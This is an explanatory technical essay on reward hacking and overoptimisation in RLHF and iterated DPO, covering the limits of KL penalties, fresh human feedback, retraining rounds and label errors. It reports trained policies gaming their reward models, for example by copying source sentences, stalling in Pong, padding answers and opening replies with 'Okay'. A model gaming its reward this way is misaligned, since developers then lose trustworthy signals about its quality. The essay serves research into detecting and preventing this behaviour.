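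Developers usually check a reward model on held-out responses from the same source as its training data. The average error on these responses can be low even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare kind of response. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model correctly scores nearly every response at 0.5. One kind of response, which the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, should score 0 but scores 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 responses would include none of this kind about nine times out of ten. But a policy that maximises the score would write only this kind of response.

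Best-of-n sampling is more likely to exploit the reward model's mistake as n grows. It picks the worthless response about 1% of the time with n = 100, 63% of the time with n = 10,000, and almost always with n = 100,000.

How much a low average error guarantees depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already writes the responses that the trained policy prefers. For a policy π, let C be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π writes. If ε² is the average squared error over the reference policy's responses, then:

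average error over π's responses ≤ √(C × ε²)

The bound follows from rewriting the average over π's responses as an average over the reference policy's, weighting each response by π/π_ref, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. (Importance weighting, a proposed correction, uses the same ratio.) In the example, C is 10,000 and ε² is 0.0001, so the bound is 1, which equals the error that the policy exploits. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 for a policy that moves this far, developers would need to make ε² a hundred times smaller.

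Using the same reward model more cleverly can't remove this limit. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that any method that works from a reference policy and a reward model with average squared error ε² must, in some cases, fall short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). Here C describes how well the reference policy covers that good policy. Low error therefore ensures a good result only when the reference policy already produces good responses reasonably often.

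Best-of-n sampling can do worse than this limit. The bound that Huang and colleagues derive for it has one term that shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and another that grows with √n, because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. In their experiments on a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers raised a small language model's accuracy by 13% with the largest of four reward models, but lowered it by nearly 6% with the smallest. On a harder set of problems, the smallest reward model made no clear difference.

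Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the most common test of a reward model, is an imperfect guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform, for similar reasons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores trained a worse policy than some less accurate models.

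### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The standard defence is the KL penalty. As the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand response showed, a strong penalty keeps a rare, overrated response rare, but halving the penalty coefficient β can be enough to make that response dominate the model's outputs.

The KL penalty depends only on how unusual a response is, which may have little to do with whether its score is wrong. It therefore holds back a rare response that deserves its high score as firmly as an equally rare one that doesn't. This may explain why the penalty did so little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

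Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the probability that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t, and that errors are independent of true value. A policy could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise write responses whose errors exceed 1,000, which the reference policy writes once in a billion times. The new policy's average score would be at least ten points higher and its KL divergence only about 0.15, but its responses would be no better. If the policy instead wrote a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, it would gain as much at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With normally distributed errors, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

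Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, though training may not find them. But they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

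Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to find out which case is more realistic. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was extraordinarily improbable under the reference language model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the reference model. This suggests that catastrophic failure was unlikely for these models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and measured scores instead of errors. Since Gao and colleagues nonetheless saw true reward decline, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice.

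Even without heavy tails, KL divergence understates the risk. If a policy makes a response ten million times more likely, the ratio in the coverage bound is ten million, but the KL divergence includes only its logarithm, about 16. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty is therefore too weak to prevent overoptimisation. A method that is suitably pessimistic about poorly covered responses needs data that covers only one good policy, whereas a method that relies on the reward model without this pessimism needs data that covers every policy it might choose, including the bad ones.

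## Does fresh human feedback on the policy's outputs prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty keeps a policy near the behaviour that its reward model has data on. Developers can instead let the policy move and collect fresh human labels on its current outputs. These labels may correct a mistake in the reward model that the policy has started to exploit.

The early experiments on fresh human feedback date from 2017 to 2023 and used simulated robots, Atari games and language models that are small by today's standards. Some researchers compared reward models fitted to labels collected throughout training with ones fitted only to labels from the start. Others collected labels throughout training, then froze the final reward model and trained a new policy against it.

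### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally had a judge compare one- to two-second clips of an agent's play throughout training, but less often as training went on. Each time the total number of training steps doubled, the number of queries per step fell by about half. This gave the agent a decent reward model early on and saved some labels for situations it reached later.

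To test whether the later labels mattered, the team ran a version that gathered all its comparisons at the beginning. A program used the true score to label about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

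Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. Testing the reward model on more clips of the same untrained player would not have revealed this gap.

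Results with language models were more mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a story excerpt in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

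In the offline condition, all the labels covered outputs of the original model. In the online condition, labellers also judged the policy during training, on this schedule:

labels required before episode n = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

An episode is one response written during training, and training used two million. N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, and N is the final total. Under the formula, labellers provide 19% of the remaining labels in the first tenth of training, 75% by the halfway point and 1% in the last tenth. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far.

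Labellers from the same pool that had supplied the training labels then compared the finished models' outputs, so the results show which model pleased that pool more:

| Task | Labels per model | Online model preferred to offline |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

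The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but both figures favour online labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks showed no difference because they need so little data. A language model can learn to recognise a happy sentence from very few examples, and what it learns apparently still applies after the policy changes.

Online training's advantage over offline training in summarisation may partly be due to chance. On the Reddit posts, an online model trained with 30,000 labels beat one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so chance differences between training runs can evidently produce a gap almost as large as the one between online and offline training. Repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. The team also warns that a similar gap on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise.

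### A new agent for an old reward model

In the schedule with the most feedback, Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before the main training and 6,300 more over 50 million steps of play, refitting the reward model every 100,000 steps. For each of the nine games, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, even though this reward model had all 6,800 labels from the agent's first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward rose during training while its game score collapsed.

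These reward models had labels on skilled play, whose absence could explain the Pong failure. But the labels corrected them only along the route that the first agent took, and a second agent can take another. Ibarz and colleagues identify one weakness that a second agent could exploit. The reward models tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they often assigned reward at slightly the wrong moment. If a reward model gives reward just before the agent picks up a treasure, for example, an agent might learn to approach the treasure repeatedly without taking it.

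Reward hacking was only temporary when people kept labeling the policy's outputs. Performance sometimes dropped while predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained mistakes, but it later recovered. Hacking persisted only without fresh feedback.

The labelling schedule helps explain why the drops happened. It implies about 50 new pairs of clips per refit early in training but only about five near the end. A late batch of five pairs has ten clips, so if an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play, the batch has about a 10% chance of including it. Once the exploit takes up 20% of play, the batch contains two examples on average. Even then, the new labels join thousands of older ones that count equally in the refit. The correction therefore tends to come late, though in an Atari game the only harm is a lower score.

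### What relearning tests

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) turned this experiment into a general test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first train a reward model alongside an agent, the "sampler", whose behaviour supplies the clips for labelling. They then freeze the reward model, use it to train a new agent, the "relearner", from a random start, and measure the relearner's performance by the true reward.

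The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Each reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons labelled by a program, but the sampler's training between batches of labels varied, for a total of one million to eight million steps. Samplers with more training ran better, but relearners, the new policies trained with the resulting reward models, ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labelled clips explain this. A sampler that trains only a little between batches produces clips of bad, middling and good running. One that trains a lot soon produces almost only clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad to good, which a new agent has to do. This remains a hypothesis, and in a small grid world, training the sampler more did not clearly harm relearners.

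A low score for a relearner can mean that the learned reward is highest for the wrong behaviour, or that it is highest for the right behaviour but hard to learn from when starting from scratch. The HalfCheetah results fit either explanation. A second grid-world experiment rules out the latter, because the researchers computed the best policy for the learned reward directly instead of training one. The grid had an inside room, where the agent earned reward, and an outside room. The sampler usually stayed inside, so the reward model had little data on the outside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many earned close to nothing, because the reward model had wrongly given high scores to places the sampler rarely visited.

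Averaging five reward models removed these failures but did not change the samplers' performance. Someone watching only the samplers could not have told the sound reward models from the faulty ones.

McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method whose reward models fail this test has not really learned a reward. It has trained one policy, with the reward model as a temporary aid. Developers who only want that policy can discard the reward model. But the reward model must do more if they plan to train a larger model on it, or if they restart each round of iterated reward learning from the original policy, since the refitted reward model must then guide that policy's training from the beginning.

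Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because different rewards can encourage the same behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model to an expert's play in a grid world and found that it differed significantly from the true reward. Adding a second goal to the grid distorted the model's outputs, but the model still trained a good policy. In a grid with an object that destroys the goal, the same model would send the agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing.

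Later results on relearning are more encouraging. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a human-written reward. Their simulated judge compares the current policy's behaviour with a fixed reference policy's, so ordinary behaviour stays in the data as the policy changes. New policies trained on the repaired rewards generally did well, although performance on one task got worse with longer training.

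### When the fresh labels are wrong

In most of the Atari experiments, a program with access to the game score supplied the labels. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors instead, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The agents received fresh human labels throughout training, and those labels caused much of the decline in these three games.

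The contractors were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they also tried to coach the agent by favouring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the favoured movement without getting anywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get a higher learned reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart.

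Contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs by accident, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes tend to average out as labels accumulate, but each new batch reinforces a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into the same problem with summaries when their online models learned to copy. The model trained on news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and the one trained on Reddit posts did so 71% of the time. Labellers still preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some labellers also seem to have checked for copying as a quick substitute for checking the facts. The team did not notice the problem in time, partly because fast, continuous labelling made quality control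 harder. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model between batches. Developers of language models later adopted roughly this process.

A software bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that labellers should have had a way to stop the run, since they could only choose the best of four outputs and could not report that something had gone badly wrong.

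If the source of new labels is corrupt enough, freezing the reward model can be safer. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from this reward would learn to predict the bonus, so the experimenters froze one after an initial period and trained the policy on its predictions. This worked when the early data had captured the true reward, but otherwise the frozen model kept its errors and the policy could exploit them. In the worst run, predicted reward rose far above any true reward the agent could have earned.

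### Weekly updates for a chat assistant

Bai and colleagues collected fresh labels for a much larger language model, with 52 billion parameters, because they had found their reward models least reliable at high scores. The reward models were less accurate on test pairs in which both responses scored highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them.

They also split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. When they trained a policy against one model, both models showed similar progress for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did.

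To address this, the team used the weekly updating described earlier, adding each batch of new comparisons to the old ones. This produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness in about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

The new data contained more high-scoring responses. The final reward model scored the crowdworkers' choice higher in 74% of test pairs from the earliest models but only 67% of pairs from the online models, which suggests the new comparisons involved finer distinctions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without online data.

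Bai and colleagues point out that this comparison wasn't quite fair, because the online assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings. They therefore ran a second comparison with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest models' responses. The other policy's reward model learned from a mixture of about 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 involving responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and 15,000 from the online phase. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture.

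This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on mediocre ones. It is weaker evidence about fresh labels, since only a third of the mixture came from the online phase. The pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which may also have made the later labels better. The experiment does not track hacking from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues later did this under controlled conditions.

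Even after the weekly updates, the final reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Much of the gap arose because the team calculated the predictions on existing conversations, while crowdworkers held new ones, but some remained when the team scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. The crowdworkers also rarely checked facts and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, so more labels from them would have rewarded more such links.

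The online phase collected no new harmlessness data, but an earlier problem with harmlessness training shows that the kind of comparison matters as much as how recent it is. Some policies had learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers trying to provoke bad behaviour had chosen the more harmful reply at each turn, which steered their conversations towards bad replies. The resulting data showed the reward model what to avoid but contained almost no thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

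### Retraining on known exploits

If fresh labels work by closing loopholes one at a time, a reward model that has learned about one policy's exploits may still be vulnerable to others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a current language model trained to write a counsellor's replies to patients. They trained the reward model on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. As the language model's training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

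In a parallel run, another language model had identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used them to build about 15,000 extra comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these comparisons to the original data, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy.

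The new policy hacked the new reward model too. Its benchmark results again rose and then fell as its reward model scores climbed, and the habits it exploited were mostly different from the first set. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the standard test, did not reveal the problem, since it was almost the same for the old and new reward models (78.5% and 78.6%).

No person judged the extra pairs, and the old reward model helped choose the winners, so any of its errors missing from the list of habits could have carried over. If psychologists had compared the second policy's replies, they might well have caught the new exploits, but only after the policy had begun to use them. Continued labeling caught exploits this way in the Atari games.

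## What happens over several rounds of retraining?

When Baldo and colleagues refitted their reward model once, the next policy exploited new flaws in it. Further rounds might remove flaws faster than new policies can exploit them, or only replace old flaws with new ones. In the first systematic study of this question, Wolf and colleagues tracked proxy and gold reward through four rounds of labelling, refitting and policy training.

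Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model already trained to imitate example answers. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The team fitted a new proxy reward model of 70 million or 160 million parameters to these choices, always starting from the same base model. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. The team ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four. Each seed took about 35 hours on one high-end processor, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model.

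In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. Answers could have at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at that divergence each token was on average more than twice as likely under the trained policy as under the original. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, because with β at 0.0001 a divergence of 200 lowers the reward by only 0.02 points. Divergences this large are not unusual for language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a divergence of 456 between two chat models of different sizes from the same family, though KL divergence also grows with response length.

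When the team pooled all the comparisons and restarted from the original policy each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds. This is the opposite of what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which retraining reinforces the reward model's errors. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

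### Which comparisons to keep

At the start of each round, developers have to decide what to do with the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried keeping all of them, keeping only the latest 1,000, and sampling equally from each round to get 1,000 in total. Keeping everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the advantage appeared by the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons. Whether the sample repeated instructions made little difference.

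Part of the advantage of pooling may come from the amount of data, since the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons by round four. Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation in a single round. Separating the effect of quantity from that of pooling across rounds would require a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which the study did not include.

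The runs that used only the latest comparisons are better evidence that fresh labels help. Their fourth-round reward models were trained on no more data than the first-round ones, yet the gold score stayed positive at distances where it had collapsed in round one. These runs, the ones with four seeds, also resemble McKinney and colleagues' relearning test, because each policy restarted from the original one while the reward model was trained only on the previous policy's answers. The HalfCheetah failures did not recur, perhaps because a language model that already writes passable answers needs less guidance than a simulated robot learning to run from scratch.

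With pooling, the compute needed for each refit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested whether developers could combine the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or used the lowest score any of them gave. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone, much as others had found for ensembles in a single round. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by round four they did nearly as well as pooling the data.

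The results are probably weak because these ensembles contain outdated members. The round-one reward model was not trained on answers from later policies, so its scores for them may be unreliable. A larger model probably generalises better to those answers. The study tested only two sizes, so it can't show whether the trend continues.

### Where to restart the policy

The choice of starting policy had the most effect on whether training failed badly. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies trained by continuing from the latest one overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The same sampled data produced steady improvement when the policy restarted from the original, so the comparisons did not cause the failure.

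Restarting the policy removes the exploit and keeps the evidence against it in the data. A policy that continues training has to unlearn the exploit, and long training has also made its outputs less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, so if the policy has almost stopped writing good answers, a corrected reward model has few of them to reward.

Restarting has a price, because it throws away the previous round's training and limits how far the policy can move from the original. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that starts each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result:

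new starting weights = (1 − η) × previous starting weights + η × previous final weights

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Results with this compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match or overtake full restarts after more rounds than they ran.

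### What average scores hide

Comparing the average proxy score with the average gold score can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose both reward models score the same answers, and we rescale each set of scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gold model gives half the answers −1 and half +1. The proxy gives 90% of them −1/3 and the other 10% a score of 3. The averages are identical, but training against the proxy will push the policy towards that 10%, even though the gold model scores none of those answers above 1.

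Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of rescaled scores, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

Here k measures the similarity of two scores. It is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, scores are on average as similar across the two sets as within them, so the MMD is zero.

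In every round, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence, after the policy had moved beyond the region covered by the reward model's data, and it grew fastest in round one. The average scores alone understated the mismatch that remained in later rounds. However, the MMD ignores which answer received which score, so a proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong answers would have an MMD of zero.

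More rounds might not close the remaining gap. Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the thing they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and refitting to the results returns the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition. For example, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and halving β was enough to make the one-in-a-thousand response dominate in the earlier example. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about answers that the policy never writes.

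### An unusually good judge

The models in this study are tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues justify the size of their policy by citing Gao and colleagues' comparison, which covered only two policy sizes.

Using a gold reward model as the judge is a bigger limitation. It gives the same answer the same score every time, and no policy can fool it, because the experiment defines its output as the true reward. Human judges disagree with one another, miss errors and change their minds. The study therefore shows that a small reward model can approach a fixed target when a reliable judge keeps supplying labels. Overoptimisation did not disappear even in this favourable case for iterated reward learning.

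Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, applied the same recipe of pooled data and restarts to a harder error. They prepared a seven-billion-parameter policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers tended not to. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, and in pairs with otherwise similar content it preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time. But only the winner contained the word in 41% of the first round's pairs, and only the loser contained it in almost none, so the reward model learned to reward the word.

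In each later round, the team collected comparisons of the current best policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts and added them to the existing data. In the first three rounds, training drove the share of answers containing the word towards 100%. The rise was slower in round four, and training largely suppressed it in round five.

Hahm and colleagues explain that the best policy from the previous round used the word in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it in both answers and gave no reason to favour it. If none of the new pairs had the word only in the winner, the share of misleading pairs would drop from 41% to about 14% by round five. Dilution therefore corrected the bias, but only after several rounds in which the bias had come to dominate the policy's outputs. Dilution also slowed the improvement in answer quality in round five.

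### How errors pass through the reference policy

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the relationship derived earlier, in which the optimal policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference policy, recover the reward. DPO adjusts the policy until this quantity, used as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts the judge's verdicts. A response's score is:

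h(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

In iterated DPO, the current policy writes new pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the labels. The trained policy usually becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next round. Since h measures only the change from the reference, it does not capture errors already in the reference.

In the earlier example of two equally good responses, A and B, suppose that bad labels in round one leave the policy writing A twice as often as B. In round two, a perfect judge picks each response half the time. The best fit is then h(A) = h(B), so the policy keeps its reference's ratio of A to B. If the reference is the original policy, the two responses become equally common again. But A stays twice as common as B if the reference is the round-one policy, and only labels that wrongly favour B would remove the error.

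Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured how label errors affect successive rounds. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 pairs per round and randomly swapped the winner and loser in a fixed share of them. After the first round, a large reward model labelled the policy's own responses before the swapping. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1-nano preferred to those of the model before DPO:

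| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean labels, the policy kept improving. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, it improved in round two and got worse in round three. The results in the last two rows are less surprising, because labels carry no information when half are swapped and favour the worse answer when 70% are.

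The drop at 10% is only 1.8 points on a test of 1,000 prompts, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Other measurements of the same policies give stronger evidence of a decline. Between rounds two and three, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's answers fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.

Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that the updated reference carries forward. To test a remedy, they replaced the reference with a weighted average of all the policies so far. With 10% of labels swapped, the third-round win rate rose to 68.4%. But the average also helped when no labels were swapped, raising the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%, so its benefit can't come only from blocking inherited label errors.

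Random swaps are less harmful than a judge's systematic mistakes, and a common way of choosing training pairs makes those mistakes more frequent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers iterated DPO on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker picks the winner from many attempts. If a problem is too hard for the policy and the checker passes 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that a wrong solution becomes the winner is about 8% with eight attempts and 47% with 64. The next round starts from a policy that has trained on these false winners.

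Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared continuing with restarting when there is no judge. They gave a small chat model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran rounds of DPO that always treated a response from the latest model as better than one from the original. The trait grew across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous model, and in some runs it reached an extreme. Restarting each round from the original model mostly eliminated this growth. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

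This matches the earlier calculation for self-generated demonstrations, in which a small bias grew fastest when developers inferred the reward relative to the original policy but trained from the latest one. Plain imitation with a restart in each round rarely amplified anything. Roe and colleagues found 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs that trained models on documents written by their predecessors. Their datasets were small, and they measured each trait with only 12 questions.

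### Longer answers

Answer length is the easiest side effect to track across rounds, and it starts growing within a single round. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that policies trained with DPO wrote answers much longer, on average, than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data. In an iterated loop, these longer answers become the next round's training pairs. If the judge still favours longer answers, the policy's answers can again grow longer than those it was trained on.

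Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a seven-billion-parameter model's answers grew much longer over three rounds of retraining with a fixed reward model as judge. The average length rose from about 1,400 characters before retraining to about 2,100 after the first round and 5,600 after the third, when many answers contained pointless repetition. GPT-4's answers to the same questions averaged about 2,000 characters.

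The extra length accounted for only part of the higher win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, the third-round policy won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, or 45.5% after adjusting for length. A single round of DPO had reached 29.6% on the adjusted measure, so the policy apparently did improve. But the iterated policy scored below the single-round one on two other tests of instruction-following, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty from the second round onwards, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters and the adjusted win rate rose to 50.5%.

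Answers do not always grow this much. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, ran four rounds with a different seven-billion-parameter model and a different fixed judge. With that judge, answers grew from 1,409 to 1,709 characters, but when the policy labelled its own pairs, they grew to 2,412.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify the most prominent qualities of each answer, such as clarity, vividness or conciseness, and compared the mix with that of the policy before the first round. With either judge, the mix had drifted from the original by the last round. The policies' implicit preferences, measured by h, also agreed less and less with human judgements of which answers were honest and harmless, even as their AlpacaEval results improved.

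Both studies used new responses in each round but kept the same external judge. They therefore show how far a fixed judge's biases can shift a policy when the training data change along with it, whereas Wolf and colleagues refitted their reward models.

### Less varied answers

Repeated training can also narrow the range of a model's answers, even when the labels are right. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained models on problems with known solutions and judged answers against those solutions. They compared iterated DPO, iterated fine-tuning on correct answers, and a mixture of the two. After each round, they drew 50 answers per problem and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, equations.

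All three measures fell over the rounds under every method, for both correct and incorrect answers, while accuracy rose. With iterated DPO, a seven-billion-parameter model went from 61.8% to 71.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. But when Wu and colleagues gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that only the later models had solved on their first attempt, it solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mostly taught the model to produce its existing correct answers more reliably.

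That can be a good trade for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but in iterated reward learning it leaves the judge fewer alternatives to compare in the next round. *DIVE* (2025) notes that the loss accumulates over rounds and proposes drawing more responses per question and reusing responses from all earlier rounds. Reusing earlier responses resembles the pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

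Variety does not always fall. In Roe and colleagues' continued DPO runs, the models' choice of next words at first became less predictable as the traits grew stronger. It narrowed only in runs where the text became incoherent. In one example, an automatic judge still rated the text as fairly coherent after four rounds, although the sentences had shrunk to short, repetitive fragments.

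## When does retraining reinforce an error instead of correcting it?

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their paper *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data it has influenced. Iterated reward learning has the same structure, because a reward model's scores shape the responses that the next reward model learns from.

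### When retraining settles down

Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction affects the coin so that the real probability is 0.6 + 0.3θ. If θ starts at 0, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and retraining sets θ to 0.1. The coin then lands heads 63% of the time, so the next retraining sets θ to 0.13. The next value is 0.139, and θ converges to 0.143, where the predicted and real probabilities of heads are both 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues, from whom this example is adapted, call this a stable point because retraining returns the same model.

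Each change in θ here is 0.3 times the previous one, so the changes die out. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that:

change in the new model ≤ (ε × L / γ) × change in the old model

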